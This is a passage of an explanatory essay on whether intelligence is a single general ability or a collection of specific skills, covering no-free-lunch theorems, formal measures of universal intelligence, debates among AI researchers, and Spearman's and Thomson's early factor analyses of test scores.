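# Is intelligence one general ability or a collection of specific skills?

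## What does it mean to call intelligence general, or a collection of skills?

The dispute over whether intelligence is one general ability or a collection of specific skills goes back at least to the French philosopher René Descartes. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he called reason a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation. A machine, by contrast, needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action, and Descartes thought that no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements to cope with all the occurrences of life. It might do some things as well as a person, or better, but it would eventually meet a situation for which it had no arrangement, and its failure would show that it was a machine. Descartes concluded that human reason requires an immaterial soul.

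The conclusion is weaker than it looks. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that the argument seems plausible because it assumes a machine can be in only a fairly small number of states. A modern computer has so many possible states that it could, in principle, respond to what looks like an indefinite number of situations. (Dreyfus's own doubt about computers was that coping with new situations may require a body.) The argument's contrast still applies to the brain, which might work as a universal instrument or as a stock of special arrangements so large that it seldom lacks one that fits. The brain might also make a new arrangement when none of the old ones fits, a possibility the contrast leaves out.

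### Four meanings of "general"

People who call a mind generally intelligent may mean any of four things, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from shifting from one meaning to another.

In the plainest sense, general intelligence means good performance on many tasks. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, counts behaviour as general when it is appropriate in a variety of circumstances, and deliberately leaves open what produces it. A system that only recognises objects, however well, lacks generality in this sense. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also judge by performance in a 2026 *Nature* commentary, discussed on the philosophy news site Daily Nous (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They hold that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic. They also consider speed of learning irrelevant,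 since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year.

Breadth is awkward to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there are a great many possible goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to list and weight them, so that no single scale of general intelligence exists. A partial way round this comes from Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, who sort tasks by difficulty. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that an agent solves. Its capability is the area under that curve,

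$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh,$$

and its generality depends on how compactly the curve falls. A perfectly general agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. They give the example of two agents with the same average score, 0.625. One does consistently well on easy items and drops off sharply on harder ones. The other is patchy at every level of difficulty and fails every item in one subject. The first is the more general, although the averages are equal. By this measure an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things is general without being very capable, and a savant is the reverse. The arbitrariness that worries Chilson and Schwitzgebel has not vanished, since somebody still has to choose the measure of difficulty, but it now sits in one visible place.

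"General" can also describe an ability to learn. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain, given enough time and information. A domain is a class of problems that share content or structure, such as recognising faces or doing arithmetic. An entry on the *general intelligence* page of the forum LessWrong gives the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet adds that intelligence should be measured by efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. Skill alone is not enough because a developer with unlimited amounts of either can make a system skilled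 at almost any task.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence also differ in whether they emphasize doing tasks or learning to do them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions by this difference and by the range of tasks they cover: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Two people may therefore agree that humans are "general" but have quite different combinations of these criteria in mind.

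A third usage comes from statistics. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, or *g*, is the statistical factor that accounts for these positive correlations. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that *g* is a feature of a population. Nobody can compute it from one person's scores, and if everyone scored exactly the same, there would be no correlations to account for, even if all the scores were high.

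Finally, "general" may describe mental mechanisms. In this sense, intelligence is general if a person relies mostly on the same mechanism to add up a bill, find the way home and settle a quarrel. This claim is at the centre of the dispute. Researchers can observe performance, learning and test scores, but they disagree about what these reveal about the underlying mechanisms.

### How the four come apart

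Each of the four can hold when the other three fail.

Broad performance leaves open what mechanism produces it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine containing a giant look-up table, with a sensible response stored for every possible input. Its behaviour would be as broad as a person's, yet nothing in it would change with experience, and a single machine has no population in which scores could correlate. One search procedure would fetch all the answers but contribute nothing to them, since each would be stored in a separate entry. The machine is an extreme version of Descartes's stock of arrangements. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule it out, which is close to Descartes's own view. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, answers that size is irrelevant to a conceptual point: if an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, then intelligence cannot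 consist in behaviour. The point about mechanism holds whoever is right, and a phone that carries a calculator, a chess program and a route planner illustrates it on a small scale.

A newborn child is the opposite case, because it does almost nothing well at first but can later learn a language, algebra or plumbing. Its learning might come from one process or from several, each for a different kind of material. It would have the same capacity to learn even if all newborns were exactly alike, though no statistical factor would then appear.

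A general factor can appear without a single mechanism behind it. Chollet borrows an analogy with physical fitness to illustrate this. If many people were tested on sprinting, marathon running, swimming and sit-ups, one would expect all the scores to correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness even though the body has no fitness organ. Mental tests might correlate for a similar reason. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a theory of this kind, the sampling model, in which any two tests correlate because they share some basic processes. A general factor does not require breadth or learning either. If a factory made pocket calculators of uneven quality, with a separate circuit for each operation, the well-made ones would do better at addition, division and square roots alike. Their scores would show a general factor, although the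 calculators never learn and can only do arithmetic.

A program could use a single mechanism to try to solve every problem, generating possible answers one after another and checking each. It would run out of time on all but the smallest problems and carry nothing over from one problem to the next. As a single program, it would also have no *g*.

One word has served for all four partly because people have to learn their skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, as Chollet notes, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and an observer can reasonably suppose that the same ability to learn would have produced other skills. This inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill differently. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that its engineers had built for chess, and those methods carried over only to similar board games.

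### Three views of the machinery

On the collection view, intelligence consists of many separate competences, each suited to particular circumstances and triggered by them. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who liken the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". A simpler comparison is the Swiss army knife, with a blade for each job. Donald Symons, another writer in this tradition, argued that there can be no general problem solver because there is no such thing as a general problem.

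Two kinds of competence, modules and heuristics, come up often. A module is a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of input or problem, though authors disagree about what else defines it. *Darwin in Mind* recounts that the philosopher Jerry Fodor applied the term to input systems such as vision and hearing, which work in relative isolation from one another, but not to thought and problem solving. Evolutionary psychologists later extended it to the whole mind. A heuristic is a simple rule, such as picking the restaurant with the longest queue, that ignores part of the information and works well in some circumstances.

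On the one-mechanism view, a single mechanism or process accounts for most of our ability to solve problems of all kinds. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, gave a version of this view in 1950, when he compared the child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Turing thought the process was learning; others think it is reasoning. Someone who holds this view can still accept that eyes and ears have special equipment behind them, because the single mechanism only has to account for most of the ability.

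Whether intelligence is general or a collection of skills is a separate question from how much of it is inborn. Chollet contrasts two views of the mind, one as a set of special-purpose mechanisms that evolved and the other as a blank slate that experience fills, and doubts both. That contrast combines the two questions. A collection of skills can be learned, as a chess player's memorised openings are, and a single reasoning process could be entirely inborn.

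The remaining view starts from the difficulty that a collection of specialised skills has with novel problems. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* points out that a novel problem, by definition, has no characteristic relation between input and output that past recurrences could have established. Evolution therefore has trouble supplying a module for it in advance. Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald, whose argument appears in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, reason that selection for a specialised module depends on repeated encounters with the same situation, as when winter after winter kills the birds that store food badly, whereas innovation deals with problems that have not come up before. One response is to keep the collection and add a programmer faculty, a supposed ability to construct new routines for new tasks.

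A sceptic may object that this faculty is just the single general mechanism under another name. The objection has some merit, since a faculty that can write a routine for any task is very general. The two views still differ, because once the faculty has written a routine, the routine runs without it, and most of daily life relies on routines that already exist.

### One card game, three explanations

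Suppose a host explains a new card game to three guests. Each player gets seven cards and puts one down each round. The highest card wins the round, unless two cards match, in which case the lowest wins. The aim is to win exactly three rounds. How can a guest who has never seen these rules play a passable first hand?

On the collection view, only the game as a whole is new. The guest can already follow spoken instructions, compare numbers and guess what rivals are up to, and knows a few heuristics from other card games, such as saving high cards for later. Enough of these skills and heuristics happen to fit the game for the guest to play it. But if none fits the odd rule about matching cards, we would expect the guest to keep getting that rule wrong.

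On the one-mechanism view, the guest holds the rules in mind and works out what follows from them, using the same process people use to plan a journey or check a contract. Experience of other card games helps only a little. The odd rule is one more premise, and it adds difficulty only by making the reasoning longer.

With a programmer faculty, the guest builds a small procedure from parts they already have: count the rounds won so far, play high if the count is under three and low otherwise, and watch for likely matches. The procedure is slow and takes effort at first, but after a dozen hands it becomes automatic, and the guest can chat while playing.

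These explanations lead to different expectations, including about transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance of another. Researchers call transfer near when the two tasks are very similar and far when they are very different.

| What to look at | Collection view | One-mechanism view | Collection plus programmer faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated test scores | Patchy, except where tests share parts | Positive on all tests | Strongest on unfamiliar tests, weaker on practised ones |
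| Transfer | Near only | Far as well, if training improves the mechanism | Near from practising a routine; far only from improving the faculty |
| Brain damage | One competence goes, the rest survive | Most abilities decline together | Damage to the faculty spares old skills and blocks new ones |
| First attempts at new tasks | Good only where the task resembles old ones | Depend on the task's difficulty more than on resemblance | Slow but often successful, then quicker with practice |

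None of these expectations is strict. Defenders of a general factor usually point to correlated scores, and defenders of modules to brain damage that removes one ability and leaves others alone, as *A Modular Mind?* sets out. Each side can explain the other's evidence. Scores on separate skills can correlate because the skills share parts, and a single mechanism can lose one ability because the input for that ability is damaged, with the mechanism itself intact. First attempts at new tasks bear most directly on the programmer faculty, but a defender of the collection view can nearly always find an earlier task that resembles the new one, unless the experimenter decides beforehand what will count as a resemblance.

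## Can any intelligence be general in principle?

Some researchers think mathematics settles part of this dispute without experiments. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s. According to these theorems, no method of learning or searching does better than any other on average over every possible problem. If the theorems rule out general intelligence, then the one-mechanism view is false, and the programmer faculty is doubtful too, because it is also very general.

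### Sixteen rules about mushrooms

A small example shows how the theorems work. Suppose that mushrooms differ in only two ways: they are red or brown, and spotted or plain. A rule labels each of the four kinds safe or poisonous, so there are $2^4=16$ possible rules, one of which is true. A learner finds out that both red kinds are poisonous and that the brown spotted kind is safe. These three observations leave only two possible rules, one that labels the brown plain kind safe and one that labels it poisonous.

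Two rules fit the three observations, and they give opposite answers for the fourth kind. Most people would guess "safe", because colour seems to be what matters, but either guess is right under only one of the two rules. The same is true for each of the eight ways the three observations could have come out, so any learner guesses correctly under exactly eight of the sixteen rules. Averaged over all sixteen, its accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

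David Wolpert proved the general version for learning in the 1990s. It concerns accuracy on cases that the learner has not yet seen, and it holds when every possible rule counts equally. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search, where the task is to find a good option among many, such as a short route through a list of cities:

$$\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_2).$$

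Here $f$ is a problem, which gives every option a value, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two search methods. The term $d_m$ is the list of values a method has found after trying $m$ different options. The sum runs over all possible problems. The two sides are equal for every list, so the methods perform equally well on average, however the lists are scored. For example, a climber who wants the highest point and always steps uphill does no better, on average across all possible landscapes, than one who always steps downhill. In most of these landscapes, the height of one spot is unrelated to the height of the next.

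This result depends on counting all the problems equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all sixteen mushroom rules are equally likely, the chance that an untried kind is safe stays at one half however many others the learner has tried. Evidence about the tried kinds is then no help in predicting the rest, so all learners do equally well on average.

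Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker result that needs no such assumption. Any fixed procedure for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that favour some explanations of its data over others. The guess that colour matters is one example. They add that many standard algorithms take their assumptions as a second input, alongside the data, so one algorithm can work under many different biases. This helps a general learner, but something still has to supply the right assumptions.

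Wolpert never held that real problems are all equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he says that a method does well to the extent that it matches the problems it meets. But he also warns that the regularity of the real world does not justify any particular method, since for every regular world where the method does well there is another where it does badly. His example is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method best predicts data held back from training. Without an assumption about the world, nobody can prove that this works better than choosing the method that predicts those data worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree with Wolpert and think the burden of proof falls on whoever gives all situations equal weight.

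That dispute is about whether anyone can justify learning from experience without assuming something first. A defender of general intelligence doesn't have to settle it, and needs only some bias that suits a very wide range of the problems that exist. Whether there is such a bias depends on what the world is like, which the theorems don't address.

### From a fixed guess to Solomonoff induction

In a 2017 essay, two years before he proposed his measure of intelligence, Chollet went further and wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. He argued that intelligence therefore makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses. He doubted that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days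 in an octopus's body, since it comes with expectations about hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts the theorem but denies that it matters here, because the real universe is far from random. If a coin has come up heads a million times in a row, the next flip is much more likely to be heads than tails, but someone who gave every possible sequence equal weight would still put the chance of heads at 50%.

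Yudkowsky argues in reply that some methods are more general than others in a world with patterns. He ranks four ways of predicting coin flips by generality. The least general method always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time but useless for learning about any other coin.

Next comes Laplace's rule of succession. It starts from complete ignorance of the coin's rate of heads, $\theta$, and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it averages over the rates that could have produced them:

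$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{M+1}(1-\theta)^N\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{M}(1-\theta)^N\,d\theta}=\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

The rule's answer is 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule gets close to the right figure within a couple of hundred flips, and it can do the same for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

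But Laplace's rule only counts heads and tails, ignoring their order. Given the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT, its estimate settles at a one-in-three chance of heads for every flip. A person soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip almost with certainty, which puts people a rung higher. At the top is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It discards the programs that conflict with the data and predicts with the rest. Given enough data, it would learn to predict any sequence that a short program can generate. No real computer can carry it out, because it would have to work out what infinitely many programs do, including some that never stop running.

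A more general method can predict less well than a specialized one in the cases the specialized one fits, but the loss can be small. Suppose a coin lands heads exactly 500 times in a thousand flips, in no particular order. Laplace's rule, which re-estimates the chance of heads after each flip, gives that sequence a probability about 25 times lower than predicting fifty-fifty every time does. If the coin lands heads all thousand times, Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 1,001, while predicting fifty-fifty gives it 1 in a number with 302 digits.

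The same arithmetic helps with the octopus. Yudkowsky suggests that the part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed 0.73 guess, unable to learn any body but its own. Or it might resemble a Laplace learner that starts life as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner's first guess is also 0.73. After a thousand flips with only 70 heads, though, its estimate is down to 0.13 and still falling. A strong inborn expectation can make a learner slow without making it narrow, so Chollet's example does not show that human learning is confined to being human. Yudkowsky also points out that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. (The astronauts did bring air with them, but it was humans who worked out how to pack it.)

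The ladder is less informative about how the mind works. People rank above Laplace's rule because they detect more kinds of pattern, and a single mechanism or a collection of separate pattern detectors could explain that equally well.

### A score for every possible agent

The weighting in Solomonoff induction can also serve to define intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it in one formula:

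$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The agent, $\pi$, is anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, $\mu$, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a chess opponent or a maze with food in it. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

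Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

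Agents no longer tie under this measure. Deep Blue excels only at chess, which has little weight because its rules take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. The learner takes the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit basic regularities in many environments where Deep Blue can do nothing.

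So it is possible to define general intelligence without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorems, but the definition has drawbacks. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language shifts the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for any reasonable language. But even a 20-bit shift would change an environment's weight about a millionfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The objection is serious, because the formula assumes that simple environments matter most and does not show that agents meet them more often.

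### Are real problems simple?

Almost all possible data are patternless. If one picks a string of bits at random, the chance that any program can shorten it by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that real data have more structure. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of images and tables, and most of the labels shrank well below the length that random labels would need.

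They then asked whether neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the domain they were designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. They gave these pictures to a network built for image recognition, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, although that assumption is meaningless for a table. The network still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of what it had learned accounted for most of its success.

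Language models showed a similar tendency. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gave number sequences exponentially lower probability as the arithmetic formulas behind them grew longer, and larger versions did so more strongly. At least part of this bias comes from the design of the network rather than from training on human text. When Goldblum and colleagues generated short strings from untrained copies of a smaller model, GPT-2, with random settings, repetitive strings came up far more often than expected by chance.

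Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems have no direct bearing on building real learning systems. Wolpert replied to earlier work of this sort that it assumes a world favourable to short programs, which is consistent with the theorems. Both can be right, because the theorems make some bias necessary and the experiments suggest that one rather mild bias helps with many problems. The datasets are ones that somebody thought worth collecting, so they are a sample of human concerns and not of all possible problems, but that sample is more relevant to whether a mind can be general in any useful sense.

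A shared bias still leaves room for specialists. In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network that does well with little data and a large one that does well with plenty, and added a preference for the small one wherever it fitted the data. The combination did well with both amounts of data. They present it as a single learner, but one could equally call it a collection of two with a rule for weighing them. They also calculate that if a program tested 100 million learning methods on 20,000 examples and chose the best, that method's accuracy on new data would very probably be within 3.4% of its test result.

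### LeCun, Hassabis and the share of all functions

The argument resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

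Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain is general because its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That makes it approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. On chess, LeCun said that humans "suck" because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Hassabis was more impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

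LeCun took the argument further in a February 2026 paper with Goldfeder and two other co-authors. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, seems good at chess only because people compare him with other people. Computers play better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially hard. They also doubt Hassabis's claim that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Even if it were, they argue, its memory, time and attention would be finite, and it could represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions. In their view, humans feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

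Hassabis's test is too easy to pass. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop could compute anything computable, and so could a program that blindly generates answers and checks them. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to consider real limits, but the fraction of all functions a system can compute is a poor measure of how much those limits restrict it.

Suppose a clinic asks each patient sixty yes-or-no questions and then decides whether to treat. There are $2^{60}$ possible sets of answers, about a billion billion. Writing down a rule that assigned a decision to each set at random would take about 144 million gigabytes. Nearly all the possible rules are like that. No doctor could state one, and anyone learning one would have to look up each set of answers separately. A rule that a doctor might actually use, such as treating anyone with both a fever and a stiff neck, fits on one line.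 Humans can represent only an infinitesimal share of the possible rules, and the same is true of every computer that anyone will ever build. This limit therefore cannot show that humans are specialised compared with some more general mind, and the rules they cannot represent are not problems that anyone faces.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar restriction. They propose that AI research aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and can also learn tasks beyond the human range "that have utility". They added the last condition to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks, so the comparison leaves out most of the functions that humans cannot represent.

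The chess argument is better, because people do face chess problems. It shows that human ability in one domain stops well short of what is possible. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure how much an agent can solve separately from how evenly it does so, and by their measure this shortfall is evidence of limited capability. Evidence against generality would be useful problems that are easy by any reasonable standard but that people cannot learn to solve. Multiplying twenty-digit numbers in one's head may be an example. But people can multiply such numbers with pencil and paper, and can beat Carlsen by writing programs, so the answer depends on whether tools count.

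### What generality costs

Even if a general mind is possible, a specialist might always make better use of limited resources. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They expect an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to be worse at the protein task than a specialist. The energy argument holds only if effort on one task does nothing for the others. They accept that training on one task can help with others that share its structure, and can interfere with those that don't.

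Stuart Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) contains a toy model that makes assumptions of this sort explicit. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, finds the no-free-lunch theorems "uninteresting" for this purpose, since a mind that did well in most environments would be general enough. He imagines minds with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A mind's power is the product of the three. Suppose that the following minds are equally hard to build:

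| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist wins even though multiplying the abilities favours balanced minds, since a zero in any ability would reduce the power to zero. It wins because the same effort gives it 110 points of ability in total and the generalist only 30. If every point took the same effort, the generalist would also have 110 points, with nearly 37 in each ability and a power of about 49,000. A much smaller change would also reverse the outcome. If the same effort gave the generalist 14 points in each ability instead of 10, it would win with a power of 2,744.

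Armstrong also assumes that specialists do not combine well. In the model, joining a 100, 5, 5 mind to a 5, 100, 5 mind gives 21, 21, 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. If they could combine without loss, they would make a 100, 100, 5 mind with a power of 50,000. He assumes this because improving one ability might upset the delicate balance another depends on, and he cites the difficulty of getting humans and computers to work together.

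Armstrong offers the model as a possibility and does not measure how hard specialists or generalists are to produce. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that if specialists were so easy to produce, evolution should already have filled every niche with them. Instead, humans moved into hundreds of occupations, such as chemical engineering, before any specialised species could. Armstrong replied that most animals are very specialised, and that humans owe much of their power to knowledge built up over generations. Wei Dai's objection is evidence against the model's assumptions about difficulty at the level of human ability, but it doesn't show how that difficulty changes at higher levels.

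Armstrong mentions two ways a mind might escape the trade-off. One is to network many specialists together, which is the collection view with the specialists well connected. The other is a programmer faculty, something very good at programming specific sub-programs. He is unsure whether a general programming ability can exist on its own, because knowing what program to write may already require a general understanding of the problem.

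## Why do people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others?

The mathematics leaves room for a general mind but cannot show that people have one. The longest-running evidence about people comes from mental tests, and it begins with Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). Spearman, an English psychologist, wanted to know whether clever children also have sharper senses. At a village school, three people graded 24 children for cleverness or common sense, and Spearman tested how finely each child could tell apart tones, lights and weights. All nine correlations between a grading and a sense were positive, and they averaged 0.38. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

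Spearman believed that crude measurement made the link look much weaker than it was. If two measures are full of errors, their correlation will be low even when they measure the same thing. To correct for this, he divided the correlation between the two sets of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each set. This gave $0.38/\sqrt{0.55\times0.25}$, or about 1. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the correction gave the expected 1.00.

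He concluded that whatever the senses had in common was also what the gradings had in common. Twenty-four children are too few to support such an exact claim, and at a second school one version of the correction gave a correlation of 1.04, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The second school was a preparatory school with 33 boys, and its data also produced the table that started a century of argument. The table compares the boys' rank in four subjects, adjusted for age, with their musical talent and ear for pitch. The pitch figures come from the 22 boys who took music lessons.

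| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive. The correlations also follow an order that Spearman called a hierarchy. They shrink or stay level along each row, except that maths correlates more with music than with pitch.

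### From a table to a factor

A single common factor would produce a table like this. Suppose each measure reflects one quantity they all share, plus something of its own. The loading of measure $i$, written $\lambda_i$, is its correlation with the shared quantity. The correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings, $r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j$. In this model, classics correlates more strongly with the other measures than music does because its loading is higher.

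This gives a condition that anyone can check. For any four measures,

$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=r_{13}\,r_{24},$$

because both sides equal $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$. The four school subjects allow three such products, and they come to 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is fairly close for so few boys.

Extracting the factor means finding the loadings that best reproduce the table. Software does this by repeated adjustment, but you can get nearly the same loadings by putting a 1 in each blank cell, adding up each column, and dividing each sum by the square root of the total for the whole table. The classics column adds up to 4.60 and the whole table to 24.42, so the loading for classics is $4.60/\sqrt{24.42}=0.93$. French gets 0.89, English 0.84, maths 0.80, pitch 0.75 and music 0.73. The square of a loading is the proportion of a measure's variance shared with the factor, and the six squares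 average 68%.

Modern test batteries are more varied than a set of prep school subjects, and the general factor, *g*, accounts for a smaller share of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 40–60% as typical. Some pairs of tests, such as vocabulary and reading comprehension, also correlate more closely than a single factor can explain, so psychologists now usually place several narrower abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, between *g* and the tests.

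*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes *g* as a strong predictor of job performance, education and health. *The IQ Halo effect* quotes a consensus statement by intelligence researchers, who call its relation to outcomes very strong in education and military training and moderate in some other areas of life. But *g* can be useful without being a single thing, just as a cost-of-living index is useful without measuring any one thing in the economy.

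*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) points out that if all the correlations between a set of tests are positive, it is always possible to extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. This is a theorem of algebra, so finding such a factor adds nothing to the correlations themselves. We still need to explain why they are positive.

### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, used dice to model a rival explanation. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), he represented a pupil's score on a test by the total of a set of dice. Two tests correlate if some of the dice count towards both. When tests with $n_1$ and $n_2$ dice share $s$ dice, the correlation is $s/\sqrt{n_1n_2}$. For example, two of his tests had 20 and 21 dice and shared five, giving a correlation of 0.24.

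Thomson used dice to simulate scores on ten mental tests. He assigned 109 dice to one test each and another 36 to several tests, but none to more than five. He and his students then threw all 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's check for a general factor was whether the columns in the table of correlations between tests, after correction for error, correlated with one another at about 1. The correlations between Thomson's columns averaged 1.04, so his scores passed the check without a general factor. He calculated that distinguishing his table from one with a real general factor would take more than a thousand pupils. He concluded that Spearman's calculations could not detect general ability, but he did not think he had disproved it.

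Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, and Spearman objected to that. In later versions Thomson left them to chance. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, goes through the algebra. Suppose that a mind contains $N$ small independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and that two tests draw on random shares of them, $p_1$ and $p_2$. They will have about $p_1p_2N$ elements in common, so the expected correlation is

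$$r_{12}=\frac{p_1p_2N}{\sqrt{p_1N\cdot p_2N}}=\sqrt{p_1p_2}.$$

If four tests draw on 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 of a thousand elements, the first two use 800 and 600, have about 480 in common, and correlate at 0.69.

| Share of elements | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | – | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | – | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.55 | – | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 | – |

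The table has Spearman's hierarchy. It also meets his condition exactly, since

$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=\sqrt{0.48\times0.15}=0.268=\sqrt{0.40\times0.18}=r_{13}\,r_{24}.$$

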